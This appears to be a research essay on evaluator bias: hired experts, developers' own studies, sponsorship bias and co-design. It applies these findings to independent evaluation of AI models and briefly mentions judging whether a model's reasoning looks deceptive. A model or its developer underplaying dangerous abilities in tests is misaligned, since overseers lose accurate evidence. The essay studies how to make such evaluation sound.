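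A fund that pays evaluators of AI models from a common pool therefore can't expect an 80% fall in false reports based on the Gujarat experiment, because it would copy only one of the experiment's four parts. A second engineer can also measure the smoke from the same boiler a week later, but there is often no comparable way to check an evaluator's opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate.

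### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

The false reporting in Gujarat shows that the terms of employment change what auditors write. Much of it was plain fabrication, so it is weak evidence about what auditors believe. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had argued that belief is the harder problem. As Duflo and colleagues summarise their view, auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

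In laboratory experiments published in 2010, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman assigned people to one side of a dispute over value. The participants' judgments favoured that side, even in private and with an incentive to be objective. If they had only been shading their public reports to please a client, their private answers should have been more neutral. Rules against lying won't prevent the bias if it is sincere.

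The Gujarat auditors changed their reports quickly once the incentives changed, so closeness to a client does not always determine what auditors report. But reading a meter leaves little room for sincere disagreement, so testing whether a client can sway an honest professional opinion requires a task that involves more judgment.

### Expert witnesses who scored the same files

Some American courts decide whether a sexual offender is dangerous enough to stay confined after serving a sentence, and each side may bring an expert to score the risk. Palo Alto University's material for forensic psychologists describes a field study in which opposing experts scored the same offenders on a checklist of psychopathic traits. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and the differences favoured whichever side had hired the expert.

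This could be influence or selection. Lawyers look for experts who will help them, and experts choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues used deception to remove the selection. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in return for later paid work on what was supposedly a large set of offenders' files. According to Medical Xpress (2013), 118 people attended the two days of training. When 108 of them returned some weeks later, each met a real lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the briefing lasted 15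 minutes and the pay was $400. The participants all scored the same four files. Four of them suspected the trick, and the researchers discarded their scores.

One of the experts' two instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), is a clinician's rating of psychopathic traits on a scale that runs to 40. In three of the four cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher, which could move someone near 30 across the usual threshold for high psychopathy. The other instrument, the Static-99R, relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous offences. Its gap was smaller and statistically significant in only one case, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a reposted blog article.

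The largest gap between the two groups' scores for an offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did.

PCL-R scores probably moved more because they require more interpretation. Two careful experts can read the same interview and disagree about whether an offender is glib or superficially charming. If each expert resolves the doubtful items in the client's favour, their scores can drift apart without anyone lying. There is no such room for interpretation in a date of birth, which is the kind of fact the Static-99R uses. The same should hold for AI evaluations, where deciding whether a model's written reasoning looks deceptive is closer to scoring the PCL-R than the Static-99R, which is more like counting how often the model completes a forbidden task.

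Even with a structured instrument, people can present the result in a biased way. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 experts and found that how they reported a Static-99R score varied with the side they usually worked for. Because this was a survey, selection may explain some of the variation. Authorship may matter too. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) reports higher accuracy for three such instruments in studies by their own authors than in independent studies.

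The experts were also poor judges of their own bias. Murrie told Pacific Standard that when he asked who was most vulnerable to it, people in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named the experienced. An evaluator's sincere statement that a client has not influenced them is therefore weak evidence.

It is less clear what moved the scores. Both groups received the same fee, so the amount of money can't explain the gap between them, although UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, the university's own announcement, points to the pay cheque. The lawyers on both sides hinted at future work. The hope of being hired again, the lawyer's account of the case and a sense of being on a team could each have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also compared the two sides only with each other, so it doesn't show which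 group was further from the score a neutral expert would have given.

### A newer test with a neutral group

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) included a neutral client, the court. The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess a witness's credibility. Each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then the same ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse.

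Participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. These differences fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). The groups did differ in which evidence they called most compelling, with the defence's experts putting more weight on evidence against the allegation than the victim's side did, but this result only just met the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.047). The two p-values are close, and both results are what one would expect from a small bias in a study of this size.

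Half of the participants also used a technique from intelligence work called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since it had fewer participants than the planned minimum of 206.

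Earlier results are mixed. Otzipka and Volbert describe two research teams that used the same letters from opposing parties. Sauerland and colleagues induced a bias, and telling people to consider both sides did not remove it. Arbiyah and colleagues did not induce a bias, and suggesting another scenario had at most a very small effect. The letters in all this work argued the client's case, so the participants may have been influenced by one-sided information rather than by loyalty.

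The effect was stronger among working professionals who had met a lawyer and expected a fee than among people reading letters for a study. That should worry anyone who relies on embedded evaluators, whose contact with the company lasts far longer than 15 minutes. It is also a reason not to treat a checklist or a reminder to be fair as enough protection.

### Putting a price on one's own work

Unlike expert witnesses, co-designers judge something they helped make. The relevant experiments come from consumer research. *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011) named the tendency to value a product more after assembling it oneself. *The “I Designed It Myself” Effect in Mass Customization* (Franke, Schreier and Kaiser, 2010) studied people who designed products on a website without making them by hand.

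Most of these experiments used bids with real money. A participant named a price, and the researchers then drew another price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much could buy the product at the price drawn. Bidding low therefore saves nothing and risks losing a product one wants, so people have a reason to bid what it is worth to them. (The Lego experiment used sealed bids between pairs instead.)

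| Experiment | Participants | Average bid by makers or designers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton and colleagues, storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people given an identical, assembled box |
| Origami | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami |
| Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same people for a partner's set |
| Storage box, finished | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who stopped two steps early |
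| Franke and colleagues, T-shirt | 109 | €6.85 | €4.75 from people who only saw the same design |
| Skis, graphic design only | 116 | €74.42 | €45.89 from people who chose a professional design |
| Watch, free design | 66 | €30.34 | €19.21 from people who combined preset parts |

In the ski and watch experiments, people who had more control may also have got a product closer to their taste. The T-shirt experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the same design. One group copied it with the website's tools and bid on the shirt they had produced, while a second group only saw it on a poster. The group that copied the design bid over 40% more for an identical shirt.

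A third group also copied the design but then bid on the shirt from the poster. They offered €5.26, not significantly more than people who had done nothing. So people offered the premium only for the shirt they regarded as their own work, and spending longer with the design, enjoying the task or getting attention from the researchers did not explain it.

The origami experiment is more relevant to evaluation, because it suggests that makers misjudge how good their work is. They bid almost as much for their own frogs and cranes as the 27 cents other people bid for an expert's. When Norton and colleagues asked a further 14 students what the average student would pay for their origami, the students guessed 21 cents, about what they had bid themselves. A nurse who helped design an alarm can allow for her fondness for it, but she won't see a need to if she believes that any sensible outsider would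 rate it as highly as she does. However, a sample of 14 students is weak evidence for this concern.

### When the effect shrinks or disappears

People seem to value their own work more only if they finish it. People who built a Lego set and then took it apart did not bid significantly more for it than for their partner's. The storage-box builders who stopped early bid less than half as much as those who finished, even though they had all the parts and could easily have completed the box at home. A nurse may therefore feel little attachment to the alarm if it includes none of their suggestions.

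The quality of the design also matters. In another T-shirt experiment, Franke and colleagues gave 129 students either an attractive design or a mediocre one. Copying the attractive design raised bids by €4.90, from €5.35 to €10.25, but copying the mediocre one raised them by only €1.94. This is mildly reassuring, because people did not become equally attached to whatever they had copied. But the students could easily see whether a T-shirt was ugly, while users may not be able to tell from the screen whether a sepsis alarm misses cases.

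The watch experiment suggests that people become more attached to a product when they have more say in its design. If the same is true of safety tools, the participants who improve a tool most will also be the least suited to make the final evaluation of it.

Attachment also seems to depend on how the work feels. In the ski experiment, pride in the result statistically accounted for much of the extra value. In *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products* (Franke and Schreier, 2010), 186 people designed scarves, and those who enjoyed the process more bid higher. By that measure, the bored workers in the Scandinavian projects would have been less likely to overvalue what they helped design.

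Co-design is nearly always joint work, and teamwork may weaken the effect. Norton and colleagues suggest that people may each feel less ownership of something when many contribute to it, though they did not test this. But team members may also strengthen one another's good opinion of the product. This could not happen among students who each folded their own paper frog.

The effect is more credible because two separate teams found it with very different products. Still, most participants were students, the samples were small and most of the goods were cheap. The result for the first storage box was only just statistically significant. A bid also measures how much someone wants to own a thing, and paying extra for a souvenir of one's own work is not irrational. The 40% premium on a T-shirt can't tell us by how many percentage points a nurse who helped design an alarm would overestimate its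 detection rate.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these researchers tested a safety tool that its professional users had helped to design. Researchers could do so by adapting the T-shirt experiment. They could randomly assign nurses to help design a sepsis alarm, to spend the same number of hours learning to use it, or to have no contact with it. All the nurses would then review the same patient records and estimate what share of sepsis cases the alarm had caught, a figure the researchers would already know. If the co-designers gave higher estimates than the nurses who had only learned to use the alarm, familiarity could not explain the difference.

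The researchers should also plant some faults in the alarm's output. Co-designers know why the tool works as it does, so they might find more of these faults but still overrate its overall performance. In that case, a hospital would want them to look for defects but not to decide whether to buy it.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that nurses' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and that co-design adds five points, enough to reverse a close decision between two alarms. The researchers would then need about 140 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few design teams have room for 140 nurses, so the researchers would probably have to run many small co-design projects at different hospitals and combine the results.

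## Comparisons of developers' own evaluations with independent ones

Without that experiment, the best evidence comes from tools and programmes that both their builders and outsiders have tested. The *developer effect* is the difference between the results builders report and those outsiders report. Reviewers estimate it by meta-analysis. They collect every study they can find of a certain kind of tool, sort the studies by whether a builder took part, and compare the average results of the two groups.

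To average the results, reviewers have to put them on a common scale. In education and crime prevention this is usually the *effect size*, the difference in average score between people who got the programme and those who did not, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is an effect size of 0.2.

Effect sizes from different studies are less comparable than they look. The working paper *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* draws on 197 studies of early reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries. One extra word read per minute equalled between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the study. So if developers and independent evaluators use different tests or study different children, their effect sizes can differ even when the children learn the same amount. Reviewers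 try to adjust for these differences, but they can do so only when the original studies recorded them.

### Instruments for predicting violence

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) looked for a developer effect in nine instruments that clinicians use to judge whether someone will offend. One was the Static-99, an earlier version of the instrument that the hired experts scored in Murrie's experiment. The review covered 30,165 people in 104 samples, and the original researchers supplied unpublished data for 65 of them. About 31% of the people offended during follow-up, which averaged four and a half years.

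The reviewers compared *diagnostic odds ratios*, the odds that an instrument flags someone who goes on to offend divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A ratio of 1 means that the instrument flags both groups at the same rate. The ratio was 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) in studies that had one of the instrument's designers as an author, and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in independent studies. If an instrument flags half of the people who do not offend, it would flag about 86% of those who do at the first ratio and about 75% at the second.

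Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the result is fragile. The main analysis grouped people at moderate risk with those at high risk. When the reviewers grouped them with those at low risk instead, the gap was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.31). It also lost significance when they counted an instrument's translators as designers (*p* = 0.13), and was borderline when they adjusted for the type of offence and the samples' age and ethnic make-up (*p* = 0.08). But with so few designers' samples, these results are weak evidence that the effect is absent.

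Singh and colleagues concluded that the effect was specific to articles in peer-reviewed journals. This conclusion is hard to accept because designers contributed only two samples from outside the journals, and the ratio for those was even higher, at 8.73.

Earlier reviews disagreed. The 2008 review of three such instruments found a correlation of 0.37 between scores and later offending in studies by the instruments' authors, compared with 0.28 in independent studies. Two other reviews found no real difference. One was by researchers who had co-written two of the instruments, and the other was in a master's thesis supervised by designers of other well-known instruments. Singh and colleagues object that neither review supported its conclusion with a proper significance test. Three reviews are far too few to show a developer effect among the reviews themselves.

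A designer or translator was an author of 25 of the 83 studies, but readers would have had trouble taking this into account because none of the 25 disclosed it as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose such conflicts, and some authors may have made disclosures that the journals left out.

### School programmes, crime prevention and medicine

The What Works Clearinghouse is an archive of education studies that the US Department of Education runs to help schools choose programmes. *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the archive to compare studies that developers had carried out or paid for with studies by independent researchers. Its one-page summary, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, reports that the average effect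 in developers' studies was 1.7 times that in independent studies of the same programme. Because the studies compared were of the same programme, the gap can't be explained by developers who commission studies having better programmes.

Few programmes have both developer and independent studies to compare. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of the analysis, which had 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, but both kinds for only 18 programmes. Among those 18, the developers' studies tended to show gains about 80% higher than the independent ones.

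Criminologists have found the same pattern in 300 randomised trials of programmes to stop individuals from offending. Reported effects were consistently larger when the evaluator strongly influenced how staff delivered the programme. Eleven of 12 earlier meta-analyses on this question had results in the same direction. In research on programmes for families, Wilson, Marryat and Thompson found much smaller effects on children in independent studies than in those with developer involvement, even though they counted only known financial conflicts of interest.

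In medicine the equivalent is *sponsorship bias*, the tendency of company-funded research to favour the company's product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

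The review was much less conclusive about harms, which matter most for a safety tool. It pooled only four papers and found a ratio of 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That range is too wide to show whether sponsored studies report harms differently.

Newer figures suggest that the association with funding persists. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80% of 106 trials funded by industry and others. Industry paid for at least part of all these trials, so the figures don't show how often a product would succeed in trials without company money.

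Psychotherapy researchers call a related problem *researcher allegiance*. It occurs when an investigator is attached to one of the therapies being compared, whether or not they invented it or earn anything from it.

### Bias or better use

In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner weighed two explanations for the developer effect. *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009), a reply to Eisner, summarises them. On the "cynical view", developers bias the analysis in favour of success. On the "high fidelity view", they get better results because they ensure high *implementation fidelity*, which is how closely people use a tool or programme as its builders intended.

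Calling the first view "cynical" is harsh, because the bias may be sincere. Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that she thought some cases were fraud but most were not. She said developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best.

Developers can make a programme look more effective by choosing which results to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs four sound trials of a programme and gets effect sizes of 0.00, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.40. The average is 0.20. If the developer publishes only the best two, the average becomes 0.34, which is 1.7 times as large, even though nobody has altered the data. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing results unpublished more often than independent researchers do. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation funder who expects a report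 whatever the result, whereas a company can call a failed trial a pilot and not publish it.

Developers may also choose an outcome that suits the programme. In a later analysis of 373 studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, summarised by EdCentral, effects were larger on tests written by the programme's developers or the study's researchers than on independent tests. Differences in fidelity or study quality did not explain this. The two kinds of test measured largely different things, so a larger effect on the developer's own test may be real but narrow, as when pupils learn the words the programme teaches without reading any better in general. The same doubt applies to Duke's own definition of sepsis.

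Even a good test gives misleading results if the comparison group is unsuitable. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that dropped struggling students from the treatment group when they did not finish the programme, but kept similar students in the comparison group. Removing these weaker readers made the programme look more effective. Wolf's team also found differences of this kind, including a developer study that excluded some students after randomly assigning them to the treatment group.

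In medicine, the usual checks on a study's quality do not account for the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups, and sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. But a trial can pass these checks and still favor the product, for instance by comparing it with too low a dose of an older drug. Sponsors also have many opportunities to influence a trial. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*. The academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them.

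Better delivery is a weak explanation for the results in medicine. A teacher can deliver a reading programme badly, but a tablet contains the same dose whoever pays for the trial. Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their own results (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Better delivery might improve a study's results, but it can't explain this mismatch.

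The high fidelity view is stronger for programmes that depend on the people who run them. Across more than 500 studies of prevention programmes, well-run programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly run ones. A difference of that size could explain the whole gap in education without any bias. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) argue that family programmes can avoid failed replications if organisers choose a programme that suits the population, give families enough of it and train staff properly. However, the effect sizes come mostly from comparing places that ran programmes well with places that ran them badly, and a school that runs a programme well may already have had better prospects.

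Project ALERT, an American programme that aims to prevent drug use among young people, had no overall effect on drug use when independent researchers tested it with new staff. Their later analysis found that it did reduce cigarette and marijuana use in groups with more conscientious, sociable and confident adult leaders. Reconnecting Youth, another American programme, brings together students at high risk of drug use. Its developers had reported good results, but independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely. Poor delivery may explain some of Project ALERT's weak results, but it cannot explain the harm found in Reconnecting Youth.

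The scale of a programme can also produce what looks like a developer effect. In *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement*, Kraft, Blazar and Hogan found that the effect of coaching in trials of large programmes was only a fraction of its effect in trials of small ones. Developers tend to run the small early trials, while outsiders often evaluate a programme after it has spread.

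The existing studies of violence instruments can't settle what explains the gap between designers' results and independent ones. Designers may train the people who score their instruments more carefully, but the studies reported any training for scorers in only 37 of the 104 samples. Singh and colleagues could test a few signs of careful use, such as agreement between scorers, and these did not explain the gap.

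### When developers report worse results

Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang object that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. Their counterexample comes from their own work on restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims or others to discuss the crime. They led four randomised trials of these conferences in Canberra, and on average the conferences made no difference to how often offenders were convicted again within two years. Other researchers evaluated eight more trials, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, and found fewer reconvictions, with an average effect size of −0.19. (Here a negative number means less crime.)

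This shows that developers do not always report the best results, but differences between the sites complicate the comparison. Repeated changes in police leadership disrupted the Canberra trials, while the other sites were more stable. Aboriginal offenders in Canberra also reacted very badly to the conferences, and their arrests rose by more than 300%. To their credit, Sherman and Strang looked for that harm and reported it.

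The developers also influenced the independent evaluation in Britain. When the government asked them to comment on a draft, Sherman told the evaluator, Joanna Shapland, that counting how many people reoffended would hide the programme's success. He recommended pooling all seven trials and counting how often people reoffended. Shapland added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions. Sherman may well have been right, since pooling small trials is a sensible way to detect a modest effect, but the favourable result came from an analysis he proposed after seeing the draft.

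Sherman and Strang add that independent evaluators may want to discredit a popular programme. Their example is an experiment in Kansas City in the early 1970s, which led many people to believe that police patrols had no effect on crime. The experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to detect even substantial changes in particular crimes. A later trial at 110 high-crime locations, which Sherman co-led, concluded that patrols did have an effect. But even evaluators with no hostility to a programme can mistake a statistically insignificant result for proof of no effect, so the case is better evidence of that error than of a wish to discredit patrols.

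These trials also show how hard it is to classify a study. In Canberra, Sherman told police that he was the independent evaluator, while he and Strang trained the force and pressed officers to refer more cases. Almost none of this appeared in the published reports, so a reviewer could easily have misclassified the trials. Wolf had a similar problem in education and often had to contact researchers to find out who had paid for a study.

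### Separating delivery from measurement

The cynical view is about measuring the result, while the high fidelity view is about delivering the tool. Bias enters when someone chooses the outcome, analyses the data or decides what to publish. Fidelity depends on who trains the staff and corrects mistakes in the tool's use. *Conflict of interest in prevention research* likewise distinguishes a researcher's conflict of interest from involvement in making sure that staff deliver a programme properly.

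Insiders or outsiders can do either job, which gives four combinations. The effect sizes in the table are all invented. The effect is 0.34 when insiders do both jobs and 0.20 when outsiders do both, again a ratio of 1.7.

| Who delivers | Who measures | Bias explains the whole gap | Fidelity explains the whole gap | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Insiders | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
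| Insiders | Outsiders | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Outsiders | Insiders | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The top and bottom rows are the same in all three cases, so no number of studies from those two rows could show which explanation is right, but studies from the middle rows could. Bias can be found by comparing results when the same people deliver but different people measure. In the last column, when outsiders deliver, the effect is 0.26 if insiders measure it and 0.20 if outsiders do, so bias adds 0.06. The effect of fidelity can be found by comparing results when the same people measure but different people deliver. When outsiders measure, the effect is 0.28 if insiders deliver and 0.20 if outsiders do, so fidelity adds 0.08. Bias and fidelity together make up the gap of 0.14.

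The effects may not simply add up. Builders may not want to flatter a tool that someone else delivered, or may even rate it lower to show that it needs their support. The 0.26 might then fall to 0.20 or below, and bias would appear only where the builders had also delivered the tool. Testing this requires all four combinations of who delivers the tool and who evaluates it.

Ordinary meta-analyses mostly contain studies from the top and bottom rows, because a developer who runs a trial usually trains the staff as well, and outsiders who repeat it usually do both themselves. The labels can also make studies from the middle rows hard to identify. Wolf's team counted a study as a developer's if the developer had hired an outside researcher to do it, so some of their developer studies may belong in the second row.

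The restorative justice trials come unusually close to comparing three ways of dividing the work between developers and outsiders. In Britain, Sherman and Strang ran the programme and outsiders measured it. The precision-weighted average effect across those seven trials was about −0.18. In Indianapolis, where Sherman helped to start the project but had no further part in it, the effect was −0.20. In Canberra, where he and Strang ran the programme and measured it themselves, the effect was zero. The trials took place in three countries with different police forces and offenders, so these differences can't safely be attributed to who delivered or measured the programme. Had the trials been otherwise alike, they would suggest that the developers' delivery added nothing and that their measurement made the programme look worse.

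A trial of a sepsis alarm could produce all four combinations without four separate sets of patients. Researchers would randomly assign hospitals to get the alarm with the builders' support, get it with ordinary support, or wait for it. The builders and an outside team would then each analyse the same patient records without seeing the other's results. The second analysis would add little to the cost, since most of the money goes on running the alarm and collecting the data.

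Builders who know that another team has the same records will probably be more careful than usual, so the trial might understate the ordinary bias. It would also miss selective publication, because both teams would have to publish. Researchers would still need a register that lists every trial when it starts, to see how many are never published.

### What the answer means for a buyer

The hospital choosing between alarms A and B needs to know why the developer's results differ from independent ones. Suppose B's builders report that it detects 70% of sepsis cases, but an independent test at another hospital finds only 60%. The hospital should buy B if B would detect 70% of cases there, but A if B would detect only 60%.

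If the builders' figure is biased, the hospital should disregard it and buy A. But the builders may have got 70% because they trained nurses to record patients' temperature and blood pressure promptly, which gave the alarm better data. In that case the independent test understates how well the alarm can work when nurses have that training. The hospital should then buy B if it can get the same training and is willing to pay for it. Otherwise it should still buy A.

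Some developers make this kind of support a condition of using their programme. The Nurse–Family Partnership, an American programme in which nurses visit low-income mothers, requires local organisations to sign a contract committing them to send their nurses for training, follow its guidelines and use its information system. Regulators should care about such contracts as much as about the accuracy figures if fidelity explains most of the developer effect. If the effect is mostly due to bias, the contracts would add to the cost and do little to bring results closer to the developers' figures.

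Developers also argue that an outside test can come too early and end a promising programme before they have worked out how to run it. That is a fair concern, but a developer can blame poor delivery for almost any bad result. The developer should therefore write down before the trial what counts as proper use, and the evaluator should measure whether staff achieved it. If a tool or programme fails even where staff used it properly, as Reconnecting Youth did, the developer can no longer blame delivery.

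In tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, bias and fidelity may have opposite effects. A company's engineers probably know best how to get a model to perform, so their skill should make a test reveal more danger, while the company's commercial interest favours finding less. Outsiders might then miss an ability because they lack the skill to bring it out, and the company might miss it because it did not look very hard. Their results would agree, so a comparison would show no developer effect.

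## Studies of whether user involvement improves tools

Since the 1970s, information systems researchers have asked whether software is better when its future users help make it. They mostly studied business software rather than safety tools, but their results suggest what user involvement can improve and why the improvement is hard to measure.

The early results were discouraging. *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) reports that Ives and Olson found a benefit in only 36% of 22 studies published up to 1981, and that Cavaye found one in 37% of 19 studies from 1982 to 1992. Bano and Zowghi's own review of 87 studies was more favourable, but its abstract and body give different totals. The abstract lists 52 studies as positive (60%), 12 as negative and 23 as uncertain, while the body lists 59 (68%), 7 and 21.

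A count like this doesn't show how much the users helped. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies in a meta-analysis and judged participation to be "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation had a stronger effect on attitudes and behaviour, such as users' satisfaction and how much they used the system, than on productivity, such as team performance and project quality. A meta-analysis of participation in management more broadly found a similar effect on attitudes but a larger one on productivity.

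Getting people to use a safety tool more is useful, but it doesn't make the tool more accurate. He and King advise fitting participation to its purpose. If the aim is acceptance, participation should help users feel that the system matters to them, and if the aim is productivity, users should teach the builders about the work.

Participation also has drawbacks. Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, found mostly positive correlations between participation and system success, but one study in their review linked participation to worse results on time and budget measures. Another linked it to more conflict within the project team. A third found that data quality could suffer depending on whether users or professional developers were mainly responsible for building the system. Abelein and Paech suggest that users may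 have lacked technical knowledge.

### When users rate their own project

These studies usually measure success by user satisfaction, partly because the financial return on a software system is hard to calculate. Satisfaction is a weak measure when the people rating a system also helped to make it. The experiments with T-shirts and storage boxes suggest that they may value it more because it is partly their own. They may also remember having more influence over a project if it went well. And if one questionnaire asks people both how much they took part and how good the system is, a cheerful person may rate both highly.

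A small calculation shows how much cheerfulness alone could matter. Suppose that real participation and real quality are unrelated. Each answer is the sum of the real amount, which has a variance of 1, and the respondent's mood, which has a variance of 0.5. The two answers have only the mood in common, so

correlation = 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

Researchers would usually call that a moderate correlation, even though participation did not improve quality in this example. The variances are invented, and mood may matter less in real surveys. Still, Hwang and Thorn's meta-analysis of 25 studies, *The effect of user engagement on system success*, found what it calls moderate correlations between participation and outcomes such as system quality and use. Correlations of that size cannot rule out this explanation.

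Bano and Zowghi suspect that a study's method affects its result, and point out that 53% of the positive studies were surveys. But surveys also made up 53% of all the studies they reviewed, so this figure is no evidence that surveys are more likely than other methods to produce a positive result.

Inflated ratings could explain why He and King found larger effects on attitudes than on productivity, but it could also be that participation pleased people more than it improved the software. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need ratings from users who had no part in the design or, better, records of errors and completed work.

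### Surgeons who invent devices

Patent records can be used to assess users' contributions to medical devices without relying on users' opinions of their own work. *Physician-industry cooperation in the medical device industry* (Chatterji, Fabrizio and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with a list of American physicians. Physicians accounted for almost 20% of about 26,000 device patents filed in the United States from 1990 to 1996, and by two measures their patents had more influence on later inventions than other patents did.

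The fact that some users are productive inventors doesn't show that a company would gain by involving more of them. Physicians who file patents are an unusual group, and companies may seek out those whose ideas already look promising. A better test would compare companies for which working with physicians became harder, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the ideas, with companies that were unaffected.

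In March 2005 the US Department of Justice began to investigate Biomet, DePuy, Smith & Nephew, Stryker and Zimmer, which together sold about 95% of the artificial hips and knees in the United States. It alleged that they paid surgeons to favour their products. In September 2007 all five signed agreements with the department, and four paid fines totalling $310 million, though none had to admit guilt. According to MD+DI's *U.S. Justice Department Scrutinizes Orthopedic Firms*, the prosecutor based each fine on the company's market share, not on how badly it had behaved.

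The agreements allowed the companies to work with surgeons, but each company had to publish its payments, accept a government monitor, show in advance why it needed a surgeon's help and work out a fair market price for that help. While the companies reorganised, they cancelled or suspended payments to physicians, grants and research funding.

Chatterji and Fabrizio (2013), in *Does the Market for Ideas Influence the Rate and Direction of Innovative Activity?*, used these events as a natural experiment. They compared the change in the five companies' output after the investigation began with the change at other orthopaedic companies over the same years. This comparison controls for anything that affected all orthopaedic companies alike, such as a recession.

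Collaboration fell after the investigation. The share of the five companies' patents that named a physician as an inventor dropped from 21% to 9% for spinal devices and from 17% to 8% for prostheses, but only from 12% to 10% for other orthopaedic technology. The companies also produced about 20% fewer patents than expected from the comparison, and about 43% fewer new products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their research spending kept growing at about the same rate, which Chatterji and Fabrizio take as a sign that the companies had not simply lost interest in innovation.

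New companies brought out more products during this period, but not enough to make up the difference. The total number of approved orthopaedic products, which had been rising each year, levelled off and then dipped. Chatterji and Fabrizio could judge this only from a graph, because they had no other orthopaedic industry to compare it with.

### How far the natural experiment goes

If losing the surgeons' knowledge caused the decline, the decline should have been largest for the products that relied most on that knowledge. Chatterji and Fabrizio conclude that it was. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

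| Type of product | Change in approved products at the five companies | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bone materials | −59% | −74% to −35% |
| Spinal devices | −48% | −72% to −5% |
| Prostheses | −33% | −54% to −4% |
| Fixation devices | −32% | −62% to +22% |
| Surgical instruments | +4% | −54% to +134% |

The pattern is less clear than Chatterji and Fabrizio's conclusion suggests. The estimated fall was almost the same for prostheses as for fixation devices (which hold broken bones in place), although only the fall for prostheses was statistically significant. The largest fall was in bone materials, but they could not match that category to patents to see how much it had relied on physicians.

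The investigation also took up managers' time at the five companies and made it harder for them to sell through surgeons, so they might have continued their research but postponed new products. Only five companies were under investigation, and anything else that happened to large implant makers in those years would look like an effect of losing the surgeons. Physicians' patents also became less likely to go to companies outside orthopaedics, which could mean that the investigation frightened companies across the device industry or that the decline had another cause.

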